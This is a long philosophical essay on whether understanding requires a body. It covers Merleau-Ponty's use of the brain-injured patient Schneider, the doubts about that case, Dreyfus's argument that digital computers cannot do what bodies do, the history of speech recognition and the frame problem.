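# Whether a mind needs a body: embodiment, machine understanding and superhuman cognition

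## What it means to say that understanding needs a body

Embodied cognition is a research programme in philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and robotics. Its members hold that the body and its interactions with its surroundings either help to produce thinking or are part of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, they oppose computationalism, the view that mental processes are computations and the brain is the computer that runs them. Gallagher's *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* traces the programme partly to phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Two phenomenologists, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Hubert Dreyfus, argued that human understanding depends on having a living, moving body in a world that matters to it. Whether machines also need such a body to understand, and whether that would limit how far they could surpass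 human minds, are separate questions.

Most people who own a kettle know roughly how heavy it is when full, though few could give the figure in kilograms. This knowledge shows when they lift it, because the arm stiffens before taking the weight, and the kettle flies up off the counter if someone has emptied it without their knowing. Anyone who can add could also calculate the weight without ever having lifted anything. A litre of water weighs a kilogram, so a 1.7-litre kettle that weighs one kilogram empty weighs 2.7 kilograms full. The dispute is about what, if anything, a person who knew only the figure would be missing.

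In a 1998 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tucker and Ellis asked people whether an object such as a pan was the right way up, and had them answer by pressing a button with their left or right index finger. People answered faster when the handle pointed towards the side of the answering finger, although the question had nothing to do with left and right. Defenders of embodied concepts infer that the concept of a pan includes information about how to hold one. Mahon and Caramazza (2008) interpret such findings differently. On their account, the word "kick" may make a reader think of moving a leg, and that thought may activate motor areas of the brain, but the meaning of "kick" doesn't depend on this activation.

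The disagreement is over whether the body is a constituent of understanding or only a cause of it. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is a constituent, because it is part of the scone.

### Four claims

The constitutive claim is that having a body, or having had one, is part of what understanding is. On this view, a person's understanding of a kettle's weight includes the arm's readiness to lift it, and someone who knows the weight only as a number understands it less fully.

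The developmental claim is that a learner can acquire understanding only through bodily sensing and acting. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, dropping them and failing to lift them. The learner needs a body to acquire understanding but not to keep it, so an adult who later loses the use of her arms still has what she learned. The constitutive claim is similar, since it too can be met by "having had" a body, but an imaginary case separates the two. Suppose an engineer built a system whose inner state matched, in every detail, that of a person who had used kettles for thirty years. If that state amounts to understanding, the developmental claim is false, because the engineer has produced understanding another way. A defender of the constitutive claim could accept the match and still deny that the system understood, on the ground that it never had a body.

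The performance claim is that a system without a body will fail at certain tasks that people can do. For example, it might misjudge whether a six-year-old can safely pour from a full kettle. Tests can settle this claim task by task, and the answer may change from year to year.

The ceiling claim is that no system without a body like ours can surpass people in cognition as a whole. Someone who holds it might accept that a bodiless machine could outdo every physicist at calculation but deny that it could ever outdo people at science, politics and teaching taken together.

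The constitutive claim can be true while the performance claim is false. If the readiness of the arm is part of understanding weight, a program with tables of densities, kettle sizes and the grip strength of children would not understand heaviness, but it could still answer every question about kettles correctly. The opposite combination is also possible. A bodiless system might get the pouring question wrong only because nobody had written down the facts it needed, and more text would then fix the error.

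### Four senses of "understanding"

Some of the disagreement arises because "understand" has more than one sense. One is to grasp what a word means. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the haiku as its example. Someone who understands the concept can define it, write a haiku on any topic, and tell haikus from other poems.

In another sense, understanding is the ability to explain and predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowledge, which can come easily and in isolated pieces. A person can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, without knowing why. Understanding why a cup of coffee spilled means connecting the spill with the knee that jostled the table. Chen, Grimm and colleagues report in *Machine understanding* that the philosopher James Woodward ties such understanding to the ability to answer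 questions of the form "what if things had been different?"

Knowing how to do something is another kind of understanding. A waiter who can pour from a heavy pot without spilling understands something about pots, and much of it is tacit knowledge, which he shows in what he does but could not fully put into words. Skill and explanation may be connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that people sometimes grasp how the parts of a thing depend on one another by handling it, and only later represent that structure in their minds. The body would then contribute to explanation, though handling a thing need not be the only way to understand how it works.

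Finally, understanding can mean experiencing something as meaningful. Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The daughter can use the word correctly but lacks the experience. In a milder case, a person may know that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth and still gain something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Experience of this kind is not the same as the "aha!" feeling, which conspiracy theorists often have. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding.

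The case that understanding needs a body looks much stronger for knowing how to do things and for experience than for explanation, where a diagram or an equation often helps more than physical handling. An argument that starts with skill at pouring liquids and ends with a conclusion about understanding physics needs to show how the two are connected.

### Three philosophers of experience

Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), the founder of phenomenology, studied how things appear to the person who experiences them and put aside theories about what causes the appearance. Someone who looks at a kettle has only its near side in view, yet sees a kettle with a back, an inside and a place on the counter. Husserl called these hidden sides and indeterminate surroundings the "horizon". They shape how a person perceives a thing, although she does not notice them individually.

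In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), once Husserl's assistant, described people as already engaged in a world of tasks, tools and other people before they stop to observe anything. He therefore thought it a mistake to begin an account of understanding with an onlooker. A host making tea reaches for the kettle because a guest is waiting, without first inspecting it, listing its properties and assigning it a use. She looks at it as an object mainly when it breaks.

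In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961) argued that the body is a person's means of having a world at all. He wrote that "the subject that I am, when taken concretely, is inseparable from this body". He used the term motor intentionality for the way the body is directed at things in action, without a thought that describes them, and developed the idea through the case of Schneider, a brain-injured soldier.

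All three described experience in beings that have it. Their work bears on the constitutive claim, at least for people, and on the sense of understanding in which something is meaningful to someone. It does not by itself show that a device with no experience must give wrong answers. Dreyfus tried to establish that further claim by arguing that a digital computer cannot do what a body does.

### How researchers define and test machine understanding

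A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. The simplest ones take in only text and have no sensors or limbs.

Whether such a system understands anything was already the subject of a heated debate when Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed the arguments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided. One reason is that researchers disagree about what would count. Chen and colleagues bring this out with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula

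d = ½ × g × t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on a certain test EQUATION gets 76% right and LOOK-UP gets 83%. Which of them understands falling objects better?

On what the paper calls model-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, and EQUATION has the better claim to understanding because it contains the relation between time and distance. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do. LOOK-UP cannot answer questions about times missing from its table, so these accounts do not favour it, although they may seem to. A test score can therefore be the understanding itself or only a sign of it, depending on the account, and people who do not say which they mean will misunderstand each other.

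A theorist can add requirements to either account. One possible requirement concerns the system's history. An image classifier's "class 949" is a class of strawberries because its training pictures were of strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. Some philosophers think language models inherit a similar connection from the people who wrote their training text. Critics reply that grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it is about, has to come through a system's own senses and movements. The other possible requirement is experience, as with the daughter and love. A constitutive claim about the body will normally be a requirement of one of these two kinds, so benchmark results can neither refute nor establish it.

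Tests of behaviour designed for people may also fail to show whether a machine understands. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* explains that a short exam works for people because they misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of those misunderstandings. A machine may misunderstand in ways that no human would, so it could answer the same questions correctly without understanding the concept. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, scored within the top tenth on the American bar exam, but Chen and colleagues point out that this score reflects no experience of legal practice and may not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam measures in people.

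For that reason researchers also look inside models. A model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board, which researchers could read from its activity. Another model, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but its implied street map included streets that could not exist. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts such findings into three tiers. At the lowest, a model forms an internal feature that links the many appearances of one thing. At the second, it connects features into facts and keeps track of changes. At the highest, it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that ties them together, roughly the move from LOOK-UP to EQUATION. A system could reach all three tiers without a body, so defenders of the constitutive claim must explain what the tiers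 leave out.

### Superhuman cognition

A machine can beat people at one thing and be useless at everything else. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky grades performance within a single domain from subhuman through par-human to strongly superhuman, which means better than all humans by a significant margin. The upper limit is optimal play. That limit is low in noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a careful child.

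Superintelligence also requires breadth. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people in "practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He left open what such an intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they do not qualify because they perform far worse than one human brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

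The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and suits jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. The developmental claim would affect these forms differently. A speed superintelligence that had to learn by handling real things would be limited by how fast physical events happen, such as a kettle boiling. A collective whose members could share memories might need only a few members with bodies.

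If the constitutive claim is true, a machine without a body does not understand in the sense at issue, but this does not yet limit what the machine can achieve. Arguments that a machine without a human body cannot surpass human minds need the further premise that nothing can outperform people in practically every field without this kind of understanding, because no other way of working gives results as good. That premise needs its own argument, since Bostrom's definition concerns what an intellect achieves. A few failed tasks would not be enough, because "practically every field" allows exceptions. The machine would have to fall short in fields such as physics and diplomacy, as well as at physical tasks such as pouring tea. Since the claim concerns a body like ours, its defenders must also explain why a robot's body, or a simulated one, would not do.

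The evidence in this dispute comes from sources as different as brain injuries, game programs and people born without one of the senses. For each case, it helps to ask which claim it tests, what it shows about people, and what follows for machines. The pan-handle result bears on the constitutive claim, for one kind of concept. It shows that when people see a pan, the hand nearer the handle gets ready, but not whether that readiness is part of the concept. Nothing follows for machines unless someone argues that a system without hands must get something wrong about pans.

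## Schneider, the patient behind Merleau-Ponty's account of the body

Johann Schneider was a 24-year-old mineworker serving in the German army when splinters from a mine hit him in the back of the head on 4 June 1915. He was unconscious for four days. In February 1916 he entered a Frankfurt hospital for brain injuries, where the psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein examined him repeatedly. Thirty years after the injury, Merleau-Ponty used their published reports as his main evidence about bodily movement in *Phenomenology of Perception*.

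Gelb and Goldstein diagnosed Schneider with visual agnosia, a disorder in which a person can see things but not recognise them. His eyesight was sharp, yet a gardener sweeping a path fifty yards away looked to him like a long streak with something moving back and forth near the top. In the street he told people from vehicles by their width. He could still read, slowly, by tracing the outline of each letter with his head or finger and recognising the movement. *Patient Schn* (Marotta and Behrmann, 2004) reports that he could not read at all if someone stopped him from moving.

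### What Schneider could and could not do

Schneider moved well in daily life. With his eyes closed he could take out his handkerchief and blow his nose, or take a match from a box and light a lamp. When a mosquito stung him, his hand went straight to the spot. He had a job making wallets and produced about three quarters as many as a healthy workman.

Schneider could also perform familiar actions on request, but only by acting out the whole scene. When asked to salute, he added other marks of military respect, and when asked to show how he combed his hair, he raised his free hand as if it held a mirror. If the experimenter interrupted and reminded him that this was a test, his skill disappeared.

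Goldstein called such actions concrete movements. He contrasted them with abstract movements, which have no purpose in the situation, such as drawing a circle in the air because a doctor asks for one. With his eyes closed, Schneider could not do this directly. He moved his whole body at first, then only his arm, and made rough lines and curves until one happened to be round. He recognised it and promptly finished the circle. To raise his arm, he also had to find his head by swinging it to and fro, because he used its position to tell which way was up. He did better if he could watch the limb he had to move.

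His sense of touch had similar gaps. When someone touched him, he could say where only after moving his body, then the limb, and finally twitching the skin near the place. He could not tell two points on his skin apart even when they were three inches from each other. If an experimenter put the two points of a compass on his hand, Schneider had to turn the hand and bring each point into contact separately. He worked out from the pressure of the mattress on his back that he was lying down. He once ran his fingers round an object, counted four right angles, judged that each side was two centimetres long, and concluded that it was a dice.

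### Why neither reflexes nor thoughts explain the pattern

Merleau-Ponty used Schneider's case to argue against two accounts of action: that the body is a mechanism that responds to stimuli, and that a person first represents a goal in thought and the body then carries it out. He called the second account intellectualism.

Merleau-Ponty thought a theory of reflexes could not explain why Schneider easily reached for a mosquito bite but could not point to the same spot when a doctor pressed a ruler on it. The theory seems to fit the movements he could still make, since the sting could set off a nerve circuit that moved his hand, and years of practice could have built similar circuits for his work. But the ruler stimulates the skin in much the same way as the sting, and pointing would use the same muscles. Merleau-Ponty concluded that an explanation has to mention what the sting meant to Schneider,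 which a theory of reflexes leaves out. The theory also has trouble explaining how Schneider could use his handkerchief to blow his nose on request, when nothing was tickling it.

Jensen (2009), in *Motor Intentionality and the Case of Schneider*, divides the case against intellectualism into two arguments. The first is based on movements that Schneider could make. He reached the mosquito bite although he could not have said or shown where it was, so a person can aim at a place without explicitly thinking about its location. The second is based on his difficulty drawing the circle. He understood the request, because he knew that his early attempts were wrong and noticed when he got it right, and his arm worked. If a correct thought and a working arm were enough, he would have drawn the circle straight away.

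Merleau-Ponty concluded that a "motor project", or motor intentionality, lies between the thought of a movement and its mechanics. He wrote that without it "the order remains a dead letter".

Gelb and Goldstein at first favoured a simpler explanation. Schneider could not picture his limbs, and people may need such a picture to make an arbitrary movement, which would explain why watching the limb helped him. Merleau-Ponty replied that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, also had trouble pointing, though nobody had reason to think that their sight was the original problem. Another man could knock at a door within reach but could not make the knocking movement when he stood too far away, even with his eyes fixed on the door. Merleau-Ponty admitted that Goldstein could explain this too, by supposing that the man's sight was too poor to guide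 the movement. He thought no experiment could decide between the two interpretations. That is a fair description of the evidence, but it leaves motor intentionality as one interpretation among several.

His argument also has an internal problem, which Jensen credits Richard Zaner with noticing in 1964. Schneider has kept motor intentionality in the mosquito example but lost it in the circle example. Jensen proposes treating it as a matter of degree. Schneider was still directed at the leather he was cutting, but he was ready to do fewer other things. If so, even his good movements differed from a healthy person's, so they are not a pure sample of ordinary skill.

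Jensen also found that Merleau-Ponty had misattributed a quotation to Schneider. The speaker says that his movements flow from the situation and that he is scarcely aware of starting them. Goldstein wrote those words to describe how a healthy person experiences everyday routines. He added that the patient's experience was probably much the same, so Merleau-Ponty's argument survives, but the quotation can't count as Schneider's own testimony.

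### The body schema, habit and the cane

Merleau-Ponty used the idea of a body schema, which an older English translation renders as "body image", to explain how a healthy person's body is ready for action. Psychologists had first used the idea for a stored record of where the parts of the body are, but he used it for the body's readiness for its tasks. A man standing with a pipe in his hand knows where the pipe is without working it out from the angles of his wrist, elbow and shoulder, and from this he also knows where his hand is.

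The schema can extend beyond the skin. A blind man who is used to his cane feels the kerb at its tip, rather than feeling the cane press against his palm and then calculating the distance to the kerb. He now perceives through the cane and no longer perceives it as an object. Similarly, a woman used to wearing a hat with a long feather keeps it clear of door frames without measuring anything, and a practised driver can see that the car will fit through a gap.

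Merleau-Ponty regarded habit as further evidence against both accounts. A typist can find the letters quickly but be unable to say where they are on the keyboard, so her skill does not seem to consist of facts she could state. Habit does not seem to be a set of fixed reflexes either. He describes an organist who needs only an hour's practice to be ready to play an unfamiliar instrument, with a different number of keyboards and the stops in other places. An hour is too short to train a new reflex for every note. Merleau-Ponty says the organist settles into the instrument as one settles into a house.

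These examples describe the experience of skill well, but they do not show what produces it. The organist's brain may hold a detailed model of the keyboard that he cannot put into words, and an hour of practice may be enough to adjust it. Merleau-Ponty's argument works against the view that explicit thought produces skill, but it is weaker against the view most cognitive scientists would now propose, that unconscious computation does.

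### From movement to understanding in general

Schneider's difficulties went beyond movement. He could not follow simple analogies such as "fur is to cat as plumage is to bird". He knew which part of a chair people meant by its leg, but he did not understand the metaphor. Given the comparison "eye is to light and colour as ear is to sounds", he looked for a property that the two organs shared, and worked out the answer by reasoning that both were sense organs. He had to analyse such an analogy before he could understand it, whereas most people, as Merleau-Ponty pointed out, find it easier to understand one than to analyse it.

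He had similar trouble with stories. When someone told him one, he took it in as a list of separate facts and needed pauses to sum up what he had heard. When he retold it, he gave every event equal weight. In conversation he mostly answered questions, and the few he asked were routine, such as what his children had done at school. He went out only on errands, never for a stroll, and if he passed Goldstein's house on the way somewhere else he did not recognise it.

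Merleau-Ponty thought that all these difficulties had one source. A healthy person walking past a friend's house sees it as somewhere they could drop in, and someone listening to a story already has a sense of where it may be going. Merleau-Ponty used the term "intentional arc" for whatever places a person in the midst of a past, a future and a set of possibilities in this way. He wrote that the arc unites the senses, movement and intelligence, and that it had gone limp in Schneider. On this account, the same loss explains why Schneider could neither draw a circle nor chat without a reason. *Embodied higher cognition* (Halák, 2021) develops this side of Merleau-Ponty's work and connects motor intentionality with the ability to understand and use cultural symbols.

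This step extends a theory of movement into a theory of understanding, and there is little evidence for it. A head wound can damage several abilities at once. A later recording of Schneider's brain activity suggested slight, widespread injury with no single focus, so the injury may have caused his trouble with stories and his trouble with circles separately. To show that one ability depends on the other, a researcher would want to know whether people ever lose one and keep the other. Merleau-Ponty rejected this way of reasoning because he thought that sight, touch and movement could not be separated and varied one at a time. He may be right about experience, but his position also rules out the most obvious test of his interpretation.

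Besides, Schneider had a body, including two working arms he had grown up using. The injury changed his brain and, through it, what he could do with his body. At most, the case supports a modest form of the constitutive claim for people, which is that the abilities that let them move freely also contribute to how they understand stories and analogies.

### Doubts about the original reports

Frisch's *Die Suche der Neuropsychologie nach sich selbst* describes the case as a milestone of neuropsychology whose interpretation later met with devastating criticism. Much of it came from doctors who examined Schneider in the 1940s. Marotta and Behrmann report that Eberhard Bay and his colleagues found metal splinters in the soft tissue of Schneider's head but no sign that anything had gone through the skull. Bay found that Schneider's head movements while reading did not match the letters in number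 or direction. Richard Jung noted that Schneider recognised most objects and seemed to begin tracing only when a psychologist was testing him.

In 2003 the neurologist Georg Goldenberg re-examined the reports. He noted that Schneider, who supposedly saw only formless patches, could describe what was going on in a painting, and that he drew unusually well from memory despite claiming to have no visual imagery. Goldenberg concluded that Gelb and Goldstein had wanted a patient who would illustrate their theory of the mind, and that Schneider had learned to behave in ways that fit it.

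Some of these criticisms have good replies. Schneider may simply have recovered by the 1940s. He ran a grocery shop from 1932 until a bomb hit his house in 1944, and after the war his village elected him mayor, which seems unlikely if he still could not hold an open conversation. Other patients with similar damage have adopted tracing without prompting, which makes his use of it less suspicious. Marotta and Behrmann accept that he had a real brain injury and suggest a different diagnosis, integrative agnosia, in which a patient sees the elements of a shape but cannot combine them. Jensen also finds Goldenberg's arguments unconvincing, and shows that Gelb and Goldstein had already noticed and explained one of the contradictions Goldenberg accuses them of.

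The doubts about Schneider's case weaken some parts of it more than others. Evidence from other patients supports the claim that someone can use a shape or place in action without being able to report it. The reports about analogies are less secure because they come from a study that Gelb and Goldstein published as editors. Merleau-Ponty needed those reports most when he extended his theory from movement to understanding.

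### Patient D.F. and the posting slot

The best-known of the later patients is D.F., a woman who lost most of her ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. *Merleau-Ponty on the Body* (Kelly, 2002) draws on tests by the neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who showed her a slot cut in an upright disc. They set the slot at 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees and asked her which way it ran. Her answers had little to do with its real angle, whether she gave them in words or by turning a second slot to match. But when they asked her to put her hand or a card through the slot from arm's length away, she did so accurately, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it moved.

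Milner and Goodale explained this by proposing that the brain has two streams of visual information, one for judgement and one for guiding action. Kelly argues that the result supports Merleau-Ponty, because D.F. had a bodily grasp of the slot's angle without knowing, in the ordinary sense, what the angle was. The matching task makes his argument more persuasive. D.F. failed it even though she was using her hand, so her trouble was not just in finding words.

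D.F. gives firmer support than Schneider does for Merleau-Ponty's claim that a person can act on a thing without being able to report on it. Her case does not support his further claim that the bodily grasp involves no representation, because the information about the slot's angle that reaches her hand could well count as a representation, even though she could not consult it. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez reads Schneider in a similar way, as evidence of two ways of representing where a part of the body is. An engineer could build the same arrangement into a robot, with one network steering the gripper and another describing the scene. The slot test does not show whether people who cannot report an angle will also have trouble with stories.

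### Two routes to the same answer

Most people would recognise a dice as soon as they closed a hand on it. Schneider counted its corners but still got the answer right, so a tester who recorded only answers could not have told the difference. If inference can replace immediate recognition, a machine with no motor intentionality might still do what people use it to do, and the claim that performance requires it would be false.

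A phenomenologist can reply that Schneider's substitute was a poor one. It was slow. He took six seconds to identify a triangle and sometimes ten to read a long word, and he could not read words that experimenters flashed up briefly. It was also narrow. He could start a circle only if he drew it in one particular plane, and counting corners doesn't help in a conversation, where nobody has said which features matter. The substitute also depended on the abilities it replaced. He inferred that he was lying down from a pressure he could feel, and he found the circle by recognising a movement his arm had already made. He had learned what circles and dice were long before his injury.

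We can learn little about computers from Schneider's slowness. He was slow because he had to move his head round every letter, which a program that compares edges does not do. Narrowness is a more serious objection because any reasoner has to find out what is relevant, and Dreyfus's argument that a digital computer cannot do what a body does rests largely on this point. On parasitism, the case shows that Schneider's reasoning needed material that his body supplied, but a camera or a pressure sensor might supply a machine with something similar. The case cannot test the developmental claim, which is about whether a learner could acquire the concept of a circle without a body, because Schneider had 24 years of ordinary life behind him. People born with different bodies or senses provide better evidence on that question.

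Merleau-Ponty warned against inferring how a healthy mind works from a damaged one. He regarded Schneider's condition as a complete way of living, with its own procedures, and thought it a mistake to treat it as normal life with a part missing. Likewise, a program is not a healthy person who has lost motor intentionality, so what Schneider found difficult is a poor guide to what will be difficult for a program.

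## Dreyfus's argument that a digital computer cannot do what a body does

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. Students from its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory came to his course on Heidegger. Dreyfus (2007) recalled in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that they told him philosophers had failed to understand intelligence in two thousand years and that the laboratory was now succeeding. In 1963 he accepted an invitation to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of symbolic AI. A symbolic program stores facts as symbols and manipulates them by rules a programmer has written.

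Dreyfus and his brother Stuart treat symbolic AI as one of two rival programmes, the other being to model the brain. Dreyfus thought symbolic AI repeated an old mistake. The brothers traced it to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that reason "is nothing but reckoning", and to Leibniz, who wanted a universal system of symbols for everything that can be known. Dreyfus drew his alternative from the phenomenologists Merleau-Ponty and Heidegger. Brey (2001) finds this remarkable because few people at the time connected phenomenology with science or technology.

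### The argument in steps

Dreyfus published the argument in 1967 in an article called "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent". He returned to it in "The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior", a chapter of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). His starting point was something Simon had admitted. Simon expected machines to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but he also expected engineers to automate the central nervous system long before they could automate flexible senses and limbs. Dreyfus asked what would follow if the first job depended on the second. His answer can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

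1. All intelligent behaviour depends on recognising complex patterns, such as spoken words, faces and situations.
2. To recognise such a pattern, one has to anticipate the whole before its details are settled. The anticipation is partly indeterminate, and the details get their meaning from it.
3. In people, this anticipation is a skill of the body.
4. A digital computer works only on determinate data, according to strictly defined rules, so it has to build every whole out of details that already have a fixed meaning.
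5. Therefore a digital computer cannot anticipate wholes in the required way, and people can do things through their bodies that it will never do.

Dreyfus thought that adding wheels and mechanical arms would not help, because the same kind of computer would be controlling them. But he saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial embodied agent from parts sufficiently like those of a human being.

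The body matters less to this argument than a reader would expect from the titles. If recognition needs indeterminate anticipation and a digital computer can't have it, the computer fails whether or not the body is what supplies it in people. The body explains how people succeed at recognition, but to show that a machine must have a body, Dreyfus also needed to show that nothing else could supply this anticipation.

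Dreyfus granted in a letter to the *New York Review of Books* that a list of AI's failures did not prove intelligent machines impossible. But he thought optimists still had to show how a program could either ignore the human context or contain it.

### Milk, melodies and houses

Dreyfus argued that people do not normally identify a thing by collecting neutral features and looking up what they add up to. In his example, someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake is at first disoriented and tastes neither, only a mouthful of something she wants to spit out. If she finds the right interpretation fast enough, she tastes milk, and only then can she tell whether it is fresh or sour. Similarly, the notes of a melody sound as they do because of the melody they belong to, and a hazy film on an apple looks like dust if one takes the apple for wax and like moisture if one takes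 it for fresh.

Dreyfus used Husserl's idea of a horizon to explain why the drinker tries "milk" and not "petrol". The outer horizon is the background of the situation, in this case a meal, which limits what could be in the glass even though the drinker isn't attending to it. Similarly, when a chess player considers one move, the rest of the board is in the outer horizon. She doesn't focus on it, but she doesn't exclude it either, so she keeps a sense of how the move affects the game. The inner horizon consists of further aspects of the thing itself, such as the back of a house seen from the front, whose details the viewer fills in later. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to work from details to the whole, and would have to process each piece of information explicitly or not at all.

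The milk example is good evidence that expectation affects experience, but weaker evidence that a computer cannot do what the drinker does. A programmer could describe the drinker as making a prediction, finding that it fails, and trying another. Dreyfus considered this objection and answered that a computer would be testing hypotheses against fixed data, whereas the drinker's taste of the milk changes with the hypothesis. That may be a real difference, but a device that measured fat content would identify the milk correctly even though its data stayed fixed.

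### What the body contributes

Dreyfus listed three functions of the body that he thought no computer program had:

- It anticipates what is coming in a partly indeterminate way. A dancer is ready for the next beat without having a list of the possible next beats.
- Its anticipation is global: the whole gives meaning to the details, and the details in turn make up the whole. A beat is syncopated only within a rhythm.
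- It can transfer this anticipation from one sense or limb to another. A person can recognise a rough surface with her hands, her feet or her eyes, without comparing a list of visible features with a list of tangible ones.

He also described how a body might acquire skills without doing any geometry. Someone waving a hand at random might touch something and satisfy a need by doing so. She can then repeat what she did to touch it again. The only principle she has followed is "Do that again", although a scientist would need coordinates and equations to describe her movement.

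Engineers in the 1960s moved a robot arm to a block by calculating the positions of both in the same space and bringing them together. Dreyfus pointed out that places next to each other in physical space can be far apart for a body that has to reach them. For example, we do not scratch our back by simply extending the position we use to scratch an ear. He concluded that people have a "motor space" in which they sense such differences directly, while a programmer has to calculate them.

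### The prediction about speech recognition

Dreyfus called spoken language "the most striking demonstration" of his view of recognition. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, had predicted mechanical secretaries that would type what people said to them. Dreyfus replied in 1972 that no one knew how to begin making such a device and that "further progress is unlikely".

Dreyfus based this on the work of Anthony Oettinger, a specialist in machine translation, who had described how the speech recognisers of the day worked. Engineers measured several features of a sound and treated them as coordinates, so each sound became a point in a space of many dimensions. They then divided the space into blocks, one for each word or sound. This worked for between 20 and 100 patterns, but with more, the blocks became too small and crowded for the machine to tell apart. Researchers had also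 found that people hear the same sound waves as different phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, depending on what they expect the speaker to mean. Oettinger suspected that listeners grasp the meaning first and pick out the phonemes afterwards, if at all.

In the 1970s, groups at IBM and elsewhere began to treat recognition as a problem of probability. The computer looks for the sequence of words with the highest score, where

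score = P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first term is the probability of hearing this sound if the speaker said these words. The second is the probability of the words themselves, which the computer estimates from large amounts of text. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better than "recognise speech", with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002. After the words "computers can now", however, "recognise speech" might have a probability of 0.0001 and "wreck a nice beach" only 0.0000001. When the computer multiplies the terms, "recognise speech" wins by a factor of more than 600. (The numbers are invented, but real systems compared sentences in this way.)

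By the late 1990s, companies were selling programs that took continuous dictation. Over the next two decades, neural networks came to be used first for modelling sounds and then for the whole task. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its system made about as many errors as professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of recorded speech.

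Dreyfus was therefore right about the method he criticised. Engineers got from 100 words to ordinary conversation by using expectations about the sentence, which turned out to be essential, rather than by dividing the space of sounds more finely. But their systems undermine the premise that a digital computer has to build wholes out of details with a fixed meaning. In the example, the computer uses its expectation about the whole phrase to decide what the sounds count as, and every step is multiplication. None of these systems had a body, so their success also refutes the performance claim for this task.

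A recogniser may type a sentence correctly without understanding it, but this is not a good defence of Dreyfus's 1972 prediction, which was that computers would have trouble with the typing.

### The frame problem

A program that stores facts about the world has to update some of them whenever something happens. The frame problem is how to determine which facts to update, and more generally which are relevant, without checking all of them.

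Suppose a kitchen robot stores 1,000 facts and can perform 100 actions. If its programmers had to list every fact that each action doesn't change, they would need almost 100,000 statements. They could avoid this with a general rule that everything stays the same unless there is a reason to think it has changed. Under this rule, a robot that moves a kettle from the counter to a gas stove updates the kettle's location and leaves the other facts unchanged. But the water in the kettle has moved too, a tea towel stuck to the kettle's base is now beside a flame, and steam will soon reach the smoke alarm.

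When the robot moves the kettle, it should consider the towel and the alarm but not the colour of the curtains. If it checks how the move affects every fact it knows, it wastes nearly all its time, and the waste grows as it learns more. If it uses a rule about what matters when moving a kettle, it needs a way to tell when the rule applies. For example, it would have to tell whether the owner is just making tea or is clearing the kitchen because of a gas leak.

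Marvin Minsky, who headed the MIT laboratory, proposed giving a program descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each including the facts that normally matter in that situation. He called these descriptions frames. Dreyfus objected that the program would need a frame to recognise which situation it was in, another to choose that frame, and so on without end.

Dreyfus's main example was a bet on a horse. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and the competition. But it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey's mother died yesterday. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Dreyfus quotes at length, pointed out that people often do badly after a bereavement, but nobody would file that fact under "betting on horses", because it is relevant to countless other things. A program that instead gathered everything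 connected with men and horses would have to consider facts about centaurs. Dreyfus concluded that a computer that examines every fact that could be relevant never finishes, while one that excludes some will sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice.

Dreyfus argued that people escape the dilemma because they don't start with a store of neutral facts. A punter who wants to pick a winner is already aware of the race as something that takes effort and can go wrong, so he sees the obituary as a danger to his bet. In a more ordinary example from 2007, a teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of the classroom and pays attention to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. She doesn't have to work out that writing "open windows" on the board won't open them.

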